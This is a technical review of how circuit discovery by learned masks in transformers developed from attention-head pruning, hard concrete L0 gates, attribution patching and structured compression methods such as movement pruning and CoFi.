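# How circuit discovery by learned masks grew out of attention-head pruning and differentiable attribution

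## What a learned mask is and how it is trained

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a neural network that carries out a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs and where. One family of methods does this by training a mask, which gives each component a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, where 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it. An optimiser adjusts the gates until few components remain and the network still behaves much as before on the chosen task. This training method came from researchers who wanted smaller and faster networks, and most of its details go back to one 2017 paper.

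### The network as a graph

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

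Each layer consists of a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's vector to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that stacking the heads' results and multiplying by one large matrix, as textbooks usually present it, is equivalent to running each head alone and adding up the outputs. Masks depend on this equivalence because it lets an experimenter delete or replace one head's term in the sum without changing the others.

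The same additivity lets a component read the output of any earlier component, however many layers apart they are. The network therefore forms a graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes when one reads the other's output. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model used in much of this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in it. There are so many because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), which determine the positions it attends to and what it copies from them.

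A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test this, they ablate everything else by replacing each outside component's contribution with another value. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or a counterfactual activation, which is its value on a minimally changed input that calls for a different answer. If the output hardly changes, the circuit is faithful.

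The usual yardstick for "hardly changes" is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions p and the circuit's predictions q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over all possible next tokens x.

The divergence is zero when the circuit and the full model agree exactly. If the model gives one name a probability of 90% and another 10%, a circuit that gives each 50% has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that swaps the two probabilities has a divergence of about 1.76. Computing the divergence doesn't require correct answers, because it compares the circuit's output with the model's.

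### Two test behaviours

Two small tasks recur in this literature. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' raw scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

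Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit did well on their checks but failed the hardest ones, so it is a good but uncertain reference answer.

The second task is Greater-Than. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the same model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They subtracted the total probability of invalid endings from that of valid ones, and the model scored 81.7%.

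Their circuit consists of a handful of attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs of the last four layers, which raise the probability of later years. To test it, they fed the rest of the model a prompt whose start year ended in 01 instead of 32, and the score fell only to 72.7%. When they fed the 01 prompt only to the circuit and the original prompt to the rest, the score fell to −36.6%.

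Both tasks suit automated methods because the answers are short, the templates make counterfactual prompts easy to write, and there is a hand-made circuit to compare against. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) uses IOI for much the same reasons.

### Why gradient descent cannot pick a subset directly

With 156 nodes there are 2^156 possible subsets, around 10^47, and with 32,000 edges the number of subsets has more than 9,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. Neural network training normally avoids this kind of search by using gradient descent, which computes how the loss (the training error) would respond to a tiny change in each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

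Training aims to keep the L0 norm, the number of gates that are not zero, small. Gradient descent cannot minimize this number directly because the count's slope is zero almost everywhere. Lowering a gate from 1 to 0.99, or even to 0.01, leaves the count unchanged. The count changes only when the gate reaches zero, and because it jumps there, the slope at that point is undefined.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, reviewed the existing ways around this problem. The L1 penalty, or Lasso, penalises the size of the parameters instead of their count. It has a usable gradient, but it shrinks useful parameters along with useless ones. Another option is to open or close each gate at random and learn the probability that it is open. The expected number of open gates is then the sum of these probabilities, which is smooth. But the task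 loss depends on which gates were sampled as open, and the gradient cannot pass through that sampling step. Some of the existing estimators for this gradient were very noisy, and others were biased.

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016), by Maddison, Mnih and Teh, had introduced a random number between 0 and 1 that behaves more like a coin toss as a setting called the temperature falls. Unlike a coin toss, this number has a slope, but it is never exactly 0, so no component is ever fully removed from the network.

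### The hard concrete gate

The answer of Louizos and colleagues was to take the soft coin, stretch it past both ends of the interval and cut off the overhang. The result is the hard concrete distribution, and one draw from it takes four steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the only source of randomness.
2. Compute s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β ). The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The location, log α, is what training adjusts; the temperature, β, stays fixed at 2/3.
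3. Stretch: s̄ = 1.2 s − 0.1, which now runs from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Clip: z = s̄ if that lies between 0 and 1, otherwise the nearer end.

The gate z then multiplies the component's output. Values from the third step that are below 0 or above 1 are set to exactly 0 or 1, respectively. Because the randomness enters only through u, z is a deterministic function of the location once u is drawn, and gradients pass through it.

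The penalty needs the probability that a gate is not zero, and this has a closed form:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β log(0.1 / 1.1) ).

The L0 penalty is the expected number of open gates, computed by adding up each gate's probability of being open. It is a smooth function of every gate's location parameter.

Take a gate with location 0. The second term is 2/3 × log 11, or about 1.6, and sigmoid(1.6) is about 0.83. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in about 17% of draws. By symmetry it is exactly 1 in another 17%, and it falls somewhere in between in the remaining 66%. In terms of single draws, u = 0.1 gives a gate of 0, u = 0.3 gives about 0.16, u = 0.5 gives 0.5 and u = 0.9 gives 1. Moving the location shifts the weight from one end to the other:

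| Location (log α) | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 91.7% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| −2 | 59.9% | 37.4% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 37.4% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 7.9% | 91.7% |

The middle column matters for learning because clipping is flat beyond the ends, so a draw of exactly 0 or 1 sends no gradient from the task loss back to the location. Two draws in three send a gradient at location 0, but only about one in twelve do at location 4. The penalty's slope also falls, from about 0.14 at location 0 to 0.004 at location 4. A gate that has moved far in either direction therefore tends to stay there.

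In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put such gates on the attention heads of a translation model. By the end of training, nearly all the gates were either almost always shut or almost always open. The penalty does not favor a fully open gate over a half-open one. Voita and colleagues attribute the result to the noise, which makes middle values unreliable for the rest of the network.

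Training produces a location, log α, for each gate, but a circuit needs each gate to be either on or off. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use 1.2 × sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, clipped to between 0 and 1, which is still a fraction when log α is between about −2.4 and 2.4. Voita and colleagues set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable, and Conmy and colleagues round. The choice hardly matters if most gates have settled at 0 or 1, but if many have not, the resulting circuit is a different network from the one evaluated during training.

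Papers also differ in how they treat the temperature. In the original paper, the temperature divides the sum of the noise and the location, and the distribution function in the appendix is consistent with this. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) give the same formula in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019) omit the temperature in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, which amounts to setting it to 1. With that temperature and the same stretch, a gate at location 0 would be exactly 0 in 8% of draws.

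Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, divide only the noise by β and leave the location undivided. This rescales the location, so at a temperature of 2/3, a location of 1.5 in their formula is equivalent to 1 in the original. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use the same layout but state that 1/β equals 2/3. Taken literally, this makes the temperature 3/2. A gate at location 0 would then be exactly 0 in under 3% of draws and strictly between 0 and 1 in about 95%, which is much softer than the gate in the table. The difference may only be one of notation, so anyone repeating the experiments should check the code before relying on the formula.

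### A price per component or a target size

The simplest way to use the penalty is to multiply it by a fixed weight λ and add it to the task loss. Training then keeps a component only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than λ. Voita and colleagues varied λ to get models with different numbers of heads. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant. Conmy and colleagues adapted Cao's method to circuits and ran it with 32 values of λ between 0.01 and 250.

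The sweep has to be this wide because nobody knows in advance what model size a given λ will produce. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei found that the same λ could lead to very different model sizes after slight changes in the learning rate or the pruning schedule, and Xia and colleagues found the same. This is a defect for engineers who must fit a model into a fixed amount of memory.

The remedy of Wang, Wohlwend and Lei was to name the size and let the price adjust itself. If s is the current expected sparsity (the share of components removed) and t is the target, the penalty becomes

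λ₁ (t − s) + λ₂ (t − s)²,

in the form that Bhaskar and colleagues print. The optimiser moves the gates to lower the total loss and, at the same time, moves λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. Suppose the target is 95% and the mask has reached 80%. The gap of 0.15 pushes λ₁ up at every step, so the pressure to close gates keeps growing for as long as the gap stays open. If the mask overshoots, λ₁ starts to fall again. This is an augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way of turning a constraint into a penalty. The target usually rises gradually from zero, so that the network does not lose most of its parts at once.

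Bhaskar and colleagues report that their runs usually settle slightly below the target sparsity. They advise setting the target above 100%, which no mask can reach, so that training keeps pushing toward sparser masks. Even so, the Lagrangian has stayed in use alongside hard concrete gates. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Lagrangian as a common remedy in compression and cites earlier work that combines the two.

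The choice between a target size and a fixed penalty is less obvious when the goal is explanation. An engineer knows what size the network must be, but someone studying IOI is trying to find out how many heads the behaviour involves. Training with a target size returns a circuit of roughly that size whether or not the behaviour uses that many parts. A fixed penalty leaves the size open, but the result then depends on the learning rate and the units of the loss. Neither method measures the mechanism's size, so careful studies report faithfulness over a range of sizes.

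Louizos and colleagues judged their method by whether it made networks faster and better at generalising. In one test it cut a classifier of handwritten digits from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 266, 88 and 33, with an error of 1.8%. For that purpose, any small network that gives the right answers is enough, whether or not the large network worked the same way. An explanation requires more, because the parts that remain must be the parts the original network uses, and they must do what they do there. Bhaskar and colleagues say they adapt pruning "for the goal of circuit discovery instead of model compression". This change of purpose raises the question of which assumptions behind pruning still hold when the aim is to understand the original network.

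## Head pruning: the heads that survive are the ones that matter

In 2019 two groups removed attention heads from trained translation models and found that the models could do without many of them. The groups differed in whether they kept training the network while removing heads, a choice that still matters for circuit discovery. Voita and colleagues kept training, and concluded that the heads that lasted longest were the important ones. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched heads off in a finished model and changed nothing else.

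### Finding out what the heads do

Voita and colleagues studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. Like the first transformers, these models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which attends to the encoder's output while writing the translation. Most of the analysis concerns the encoder's 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. The training sentences came from WMT, a standard collection of translation data, and for Russian also from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.

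Before removing any heads, the group ranked them by layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique takes the score of the model's top-ranked next token and divides it among the neurons one step below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the division at each lower step. The total stays constant, so a head's share indicates how much of the prediction passed through it. In each layer, a few heads had much larger shares than the rest.

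Voita and colleagues looked at where the top-ranked heads directed their attention and found three kinds of behaviour:

- A positional head puts its strongest attention on the same neighbour, either the token before or the token after, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head links words that stand in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. It has to do so at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance between such words.
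- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Each model had one, in the first layer. In the subtitle models it picked the rarest token in 66% of the relevant sentences and one of the two rarest in 83%.

Comparing a head with a fixed distance sets a stricter test for calling it syntactic. In the English–Russian subtitle model, the best head at finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, against 46% for the fixed distance. For adjectives and their nouns, the figures were 81% and 80%, so a head that only looked at the next word would have done about as well.

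### Pruning while the encoder keeps training

That left the heads with no recognisable job, which might be redundant or might do vital work that is harder to name. To find out, Voita and colleagues put a hard concrete gate on each encoder head of a fully trained English–Russian model and continued training with the L0 penalty. They trained the gates and the encoder's weights but froze the decoder's weights, because a trainable decoder might have taken over the work of the encoder heads being removed.

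They measured the loss in translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. On WMT, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On OpenSubtitles, where sentences are shorter and simpler, removing all but 4 heads lowered it by 0.25.

The specialised heads were pruned last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every function that Voita and colleagues had identified beforehand. The group took this as direct confirmation that the specialised heads matter most. The argument has some force because relevance propagation and pruning work quite differently. Relevance propagation traces contributions through an intact network, while pruning adds a training penalty for keeping heads. If the unlabelled heads had been doing vital work, training should have kept them too.

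A further experiment put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. Pruning removed encoder heads first, and the heads through which the decoder attends to the source sentence were the hardest to remove. With 26 heads left, the WMT model scored 28.90, down from 29.6. A model with the same 26 heads trained from random weights reached only 28.41. The pruned model had therefore kept something useful from the larger one, and its heads had not simply relearned their functions from scratch.

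The same paper also found that some functions moved to the remaining heads as others were pruned, which complicates the conclusion. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntactic relations as well. Fixing the decoder kept it from compensating for the pruned heads, but the encoder's other heads and MLPs were still training and could take over the work of a head as it was being pruned.

The experiment is good evidence that a translation encoder needs something that tracks neighbours and syntax, but the drift makes it weaker evidence about any individual head. A head that survives may matter partly because of functions it acquired during pruning. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes the general point that if the remaining heads change too much during pruning, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads, and findings about them may not apply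 to the originals.

In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) applied the same gates to a model that summarises news articles. Removing 34 of its 64 heads lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, only from 38.76 to 38.67. All the heads that attend to neighbouring positions survived, and they made up almost half of the remaining heads. But a head that attended to place names was removed, even though it looked interpretable and useful for summarising news. In a variant of the model that concentrates attention on fewer words, one of the few surviving encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

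Baan and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, before and after pruning. Before pruning, only one head, which had been specially trained to copy words from the article, made a statistically significant difference. After pruning, six did. Pruning had made individual heads more important than they were in the original model, either because the heads that could substitute for them were gone or because the remaining heads had acquired new functions.

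### Removing heads from a finished model

Michel and colleagues avoided drift by not retraining. They took an English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer and zeroed the output of one head at a time. Removing a head changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads, and in 4 of those cases the score improved. Many layers still worked with a single head. The main exception was the last encoder-decoder attention layer, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

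They described most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model", and the qualification is important. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may be disastrous. Single removals therefore cannot show how many heads the model can lose at once, and testing every combination is out of the question. Michel and colleagues needed a ranking, and they based it on how sensitive the loss is to each gate. With ξ_h for the gate on head h, Att_h(x) for the head's output on input x and L for the loss, the importance of a head is

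I_h = E_x | ∂L(x)/∂ξ_h | = E_x | Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x) |,

where E_x is the average over inputs. The two forms are equal by the chain rule, since the gate multiplies the head's output. The derivative estimates what removal would do: if the loss falls by 0.3 per unit of gate when the gate is fully open, then closing it should raise the loss by about 0.3, provided that the slope stays the same all the way down. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head at once.

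Without the absolute value, a head that lowers the loss by 0.3 on half the inputs and raises it by 0.3 on the other half would score zero, although it affects every prediction. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial in practice. They also rescaled the scores within each layer.

They removed heads from the bottom of this ranking up. Performance fell sharply only after they had removed about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This ranking worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head on its own.

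These limits are much lower than those of Voita and colleagues. When Michel and colleagues kept 20% of the heads in the encoder's self-attention and pruned nothing else, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30, whereas Voita and colleagues kept 21% of theirs and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but a gap this large could arise because learned gates select better heads than the gradient does, or because retraining lets the remaining heads compensate for those removed.

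### The same formula as attribution patching

The gradient score went on to have a second career in interpretability. In the original version, closing a gate moves a head's output towards zero. Conmy and colleagues let the gate slide between two real activations instead: the component's output C(x) on the normal prompt when the gate is 1, and its output C(x′) on a counterfactual prompt when the gate is 0. The component then passes on

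ξ C(x) + (1 − ξ) C(x′),

and the derivative with respect to ξ is the difference between the two activations times the gradient. With F for whatever measure of behaviour the experimenter chooses, the importance score becomes

I_C = E_x | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F(x)/∂C(x) |.

Without the absolute value, this is attribution patching, which approximates the effect of swapping in counterfactual activations one component at a time. It takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, regardless of how many components the network has.

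For example, suppose a head outputs (3, 1) on the normal prompt and (1, 1) on the counterfactual one, and the gradient of the loss is (−0.2, 0.5). The original score is |3 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.5| = 0.1. The counterfactual score uses the difference between the two outputs, (2, 0), so it is |2 × (−0.2) + 0 × 0.5| = 0.4. The second number in the head's output drops out because it is the same for both prompts. A head with identical outputs on both prompts would score zero, even if the model needed it for other purposes.

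Without the absolute value, opposite effects on different prompts can cancel again, but the sign shows whether a component promotes or suppresses the behaviour.

The matching formulas do not prove that attribution patching came from pruning. Michel and colleagues traced their score to an earlier method for pruning image networks, which estimates the effect of a removal from the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and anyone who linearises a removal will get a similar score. Conmy and colleagues did take the score directly from pruning. They adapted it to MLPs and to each head's query, key and value, and compared it with learned masks. By then, both pruning methods from 2019 were being used for circuit discovery.

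### Fixing the number of heads

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, provide the comparison needed to separate the effect of better selection from that of retraining. Their own, practical aim was to choose the number of heads to keep, K, in advance, which a fixed penalty does not allow. With the gates of Voita and colleagues, raising the penalty weight from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of surviving heads from 30 to 11, and some increases in the weight left more heads than before.

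Their method gives each head a learned weight, adds random noise to all the weights and keeps the K heads with the highest totals. Picking the top K has no useful gradient, so during training they replace it with K rounds of softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to 1. After each round, every head's score r changes according to the share g that it has just received:

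r ← r + log(1 − g).

A head with a share of 0.9 loses 2.3 points, while one with a share of 0.1 loses only 0.1, so the next round favours heads that the method has not yet picked. A head's gate is the sum of its shares across rounds, and the gates add up to exactly K. As the temperature falls, the shares sharpen until about K gates are close to 1 and the others are close to 0.

In the first of two setups, Li and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only the gates, which tests head selection by itself. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, accuracy stayed above 70% with the learned gates, compared with less than 50% with the gradient ranking of Michel and colleagues. In a translation model with 24 of 72 heads left, BLEU stayed above 20 with the learned gates but fell to about zero with the gradient ranking. Learned gates are evidently much better than the gradient ranking for choosing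 a small set of heads that work together.

The second version trained the weights along with the gates, and the results improved again. BERT lost only 5.5 points of accuracy with 12 heads left, and the translation model lost 4.22 BLEU with 4. At almost every size, the methods that retrained the weights, including that of Voita and colleagues, beat those that did not. In one BERT run, the set of selected heads stopped changing after 14,000 steps, but accuracy kept rising as those heads continued to train.

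Both explanations for the gap therefore hold. Retraining has no downside for an engineer, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know how many heads the original model relied on. It makes the heads look more redundant than they were, because part of the small network's performance comes from training that the original never had.

### Gates on language models

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested whether the 2019 result holds for general language models prompted to translate. They trained L0 gates on the heads of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and BLOOM (3 billion) with English–French sentence pairs. Only around 10% of the gates closed, and no small group of specialist heads emerged. The masks they show come from a single penalty weight, and a higher one would presumably have closed more gates. They concede that how far a model can be pruned depends on the pruning technique. Their result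 casts doubt on the idea that any transformer that translates needs only a handful of heads, but it does not provide a figure comparable to 38 out of 48.

Another weakness of the 2019 reading is that open and closed gates are ambiguous. A closed gate may belong to a head that does nothing or to one that does harm, and without a penalty, a gate may stay open only because nothing pushes it shut. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Causal Head Gating* by fitting the gates twice on a frozen model. Both fits start from the same gates, but a weak extra term pushes all of them open in one fit and shut in the other. Heads are "facilitating" if their gates stay open in both fits, "interfering" if their gates stay shut in both, and "irrelevant" if their gates follow the push.

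In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method classified 63% of heads as irrelevant to a set of syntax problems and 26% as facilitating. For mathematics problems, it classified 53% as facilitating. Nam and colleagues checked the labels by switching heads off, and performance fell, rose or stayed the same, as expected from the labels.

The labels were much less stable from one run to the next. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On the syntax problems, around 70% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. The labels were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in every run. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. If so, a head's survival in a single run shows that it belongs to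 one sufficient set, but the model might perform equally well with another. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the method to heads that contribute to overconfident errors.

### Where specialised heads come from

Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller translation model at different points in its training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model kept at least 85% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. Training had produced the division between important and unimportant heads.

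*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives a similar sequence mathematically for a single attention layer that has to find the one informative token among noisy ones. All heads first quickly learn the average direction of the signal. Later they diverge and learn its finer components one after another. Heads that fail to specialise keep adding noise, because ordinary attention has no way to switch a head off. This may be why removing some heads improved the model of Michel and colleagues, although the theory covers a far simpler network.

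Other recent work looks for specialized heads in large language models without training gates. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that only a small share of heads is crucial for translation, and sorts them into heads that attend to the source text, heads that attend to cues such as the name of a language, and positional heads. The name "positional" is misleading here because, unlike the 2019 positional heads, these spread their attention evenly over the input.

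In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma, Qwen and Llama models corrupted example translations, which were either in the wrong languages or in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. They then set one head at a time to its average activation on good examples and measured how much the model's prediction of the correct next token recovered. Across 20 translation directions, fewer than 1% of heads made a marked difference. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the instruction to preserve meaning.

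This is compatible with Sia and colleagues' finding that about 90% of heads stay open, because the two experiments measure different things. Lasnier and colleagues credit a head only for information that differs between good and corrupted examples. In Sia and colleagues' experiment, a gate has to stay open for any head that the output needs, including heads that do general language work in both kinds of example. Even the heads that such contrasts identify do more than translate. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), removing the ten heads that contributed most to translation also weakened two models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested.

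## Compression: a smaller model that keeps its accuracy

Removing attention heads makes a transformer only slightly faster. Xia and colleagues report that Li, Cotterell and Sachan got a speedup of only 1.4 times by leaving a single head in each layer. Attention accounts for about a third of a transformer's parameters, excluding token embeddings, and the MLPs account for the other two thirds. Engineers who wanted a much smaller or faster model therefore had to prune more than heads. Between 2019 and 2022, three groups found ways to do this with masks learned during training, and circuit discovery researchers later borrowed from their work.

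### Removing pieces of a weight matrix

The smallest unit that can be pruned is a single weight, which is set to zero. This saves no time on ordinary hardware, because a network spends most of its time multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, and the hardware still multiplies by the zeros. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei tried two software packages designed for matrices with many zeros and got no speedup from either. Structured pruning removes whole blocks, such as rows, columns or heads, which leaves a smaller matrix that ordinary hardware can multiply faster. It usually loses more accuracy than pruning single weights, because deleting a column discards everything the layer does with one of its inputs.

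Wang and colleagues looked for a less damaging block. They wrote each weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, P and Q. This is the same as a sum of simple pieces, each built from one column of P and one row of Q, and each piece gets a gate:

W = Σ z_k (p_k q_k), summed over the pieces k.

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, and each piece takes 2,000 numbers, so 500 pieces take as much space as the original. If 100 pieces remain, the layer shrinks to a fifth of its size. After training, the remaining gate values can be multiplied into P or Q, which leaves two thin matrices that need no special hardware.

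The objective is the usual language-modelling loss plus the Lagrangian term that steers the model to a chosen size. The weights train along with the gates. In the main test, Wang and colleagues pruned a 100-million-parameter recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next word as a number of equally likely words, so lower is better. Removing half the parameters raised perplexity from 24.5 to 25.3. A factorised network of the same reduced size, trained from scratch, had a perplexity of 28.2.

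Learned gates did not always give the best results. With about 80% of the parameters removed, they gave a perplexity of 31.9, compared with 31.3 (lower is better) for a variant that removed the pieces with the smallest multipliers. Speed was measured on smaller models that predict text character by character, which ran 1.5 to 2.2 times faster on ordinary processors after losing 80% to 90% of their parameters. The recurrent model ran 1.9 times faster with 80% of its parameters removed, and its error rose only from 1.24 to 1.27 bits per character.

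### Keeping the weights that grow

In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) returned to pruning individual weights. They focused on fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on general text is trained further on one task. The standard pruning method kept the largest weights. But fine-tuning hardly changes the size of most weights, so their ranking is nearly settled before training on the task begins.

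Their method gives each weight W a score S and keeps the weights with the highest scores, say the top 10%. Like the top-K selection of Li and colleagues, this step has no useful gradient, so the backward pass skips it and sends the gradient straight through to the scores. Over the course of training, the score becomes

S = −α Σ_t (∂L/∂W)_t W_t,

where L is the loss, α is the learning rate for the scores and t runs over the training steps. Because training moves a weight against its gradient, each term is positive when the weight is moving away from zero and negative when it is moving towards zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 is growing and adds 0.1α to its score. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.2 is shrinking and loses 0.4α, even though it is four times as large.

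Michel and colleagues also use the product of value and gradient to rank heads, as an estimate of how removing a head would change the loss. Sanh and colleagues add up the signed products while the weights are changing. The scores of masked weights continue to change, so a masked weight can come back.

The best results came from a softer version, which keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and adds a penalty that pushes scores down. Sanh and colleagues tested it on BERT, whose encoder has about 84 million weights. One task was SQuAD, in which the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. With 3% of the encoder's weights left, the soft version scored 79.9 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs up to 100. Hard concrete gates scored 73.3 and keeping the largest weights scored 54.5, while the unpruned model scored 88.1. However, keeping the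 largest weights was the best method when more than 70% of the weights were left.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's predictions, improved all of these scores. With distillation, soft movement pruning kept 95% of BERT's performance on both SQuAD and MNLI with about 5% of the encoder's weights. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

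Pruning did not make the model noticeably faster, since the pruned matrices were still full-sized, with many zeros in them. Sanh and colleagues concede that a small dense model may be the better choice when speed matters. Their method saves storage, and on a phone it may also save energy, because most of the energy goes into fetching parameters from storage.

### Masking layers, heads and units together

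Xia, Zhong and Chen made speed their main measure, on the grounds that two models with the same number of parameters can run at very different speeds. Their method, CoFi (for "coarse- and fine-grained"), has five kinds of gate. They cover whole attention layers, whole MLP layers, single heads, the internal units of the MLPs, and the individual entries of the residual stream's vectors. A weight survives only if every gate that covers it is open. For a weight in an attention head, that means

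z_layer × z_head × z_entry > 0.

Xia and colleagues found that the optimiser rarely closed all 12 heads in a layer, which would have had the same effect as closing the layer, so separate layer gates made the pruned model faster. When they pruned 95% of BERT's parameters on MNLI, the model was 12.1 times faster than the original if they used layer gates and 8.4 times faster if they didn't. Accuracy was 80.6% either way.

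CoFi's objective relies heavily on distillation, with the full fine-tuned model as the teacher:

loss = λ KL(student‖teacher) + (1 − λ) (layer mismatch),

plus the Lagrangian term for size. Here λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the first part compares the two models' predictions. The second part compares their internal activations. It takes several of the teacher's layers and matches each with whichever surviving student layer is closest, after a learned linear transformation. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the teacher ended up matched with layers 1, 2, 4 and 9 of the student. By its fourth layer, the student was producing something like what the original produced by its ninth.

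The smaller model can keep its accuracy because its weights train throughout pruning. Xia and colleagues then fine-tune the pruned network again, which they call essential at high sparsity. Without distillation, the SQuAD score of the 95%-sparse model falls from 82.6 to 75.8.

CoFi's best-known result is on MNLI, where it shrank the model from 85 million parameters to 4.4 million and made it 12 times faster on a GPU, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.6%. A movement-pruned model with 9 million parameters scored 81.2% but was no faster than the original. When CoFi removed 60% of the parameters, speed doubled and accuracy was slightly above the original, at 85.1%. Pruning took at most 20 hours on one GPU, while TinyBERT, which was built by distillation alone, took about 350 hours and scored 78.8%.

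Xia and colleagues say that their smallest models preserve more than 90% of the original's accuracy on every dataset, but their figures show an exception. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the score, a correlation, dropped from 61.2 to 35.6.

### What the user of a compressed model needs

Someone who runs a question-answering model on a phone needs correct answers quickly and in limited memory, however the model reaches them. Sanh and colleagues add that people can use a model that fits on a phone without sending private data to a server, and that compression could let small research teams study models they otherwise couldn't run.

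A good perplexity score doesn't guarantee that a compressed model will perform well on a particular task. *FN-Prune* (2026) therefore recommends testing the model's behaviour on its intended tasks before deployment, especially where errors have serious consequences.

Five assumptions follow from this purpose, and all are sound for compression. Circuit discovery started out with them and has since given up some:

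| Assumption | Why it suits compression | What became of it in circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A removed part becomes zero | A deleted part outputs nothing | Dropped early: Conmy and colleagues used counterfactual activations in 2023 |
| Success means task performance | Users see only the answers | Persisted in part: the target is often the full model's output, but still only its output |
| Surviving weights may adapt | Retraining recovers accuracy | Dropped early: Cao and colleagues froze the weights in 2021 |
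| The unit is whatever hardware can skip | Removing anything else saves no time | Dropped by 2024: Bhaskar and colleagues masked edges |
| Any small subnetwork that works will do | One good model is enough | Persisted |

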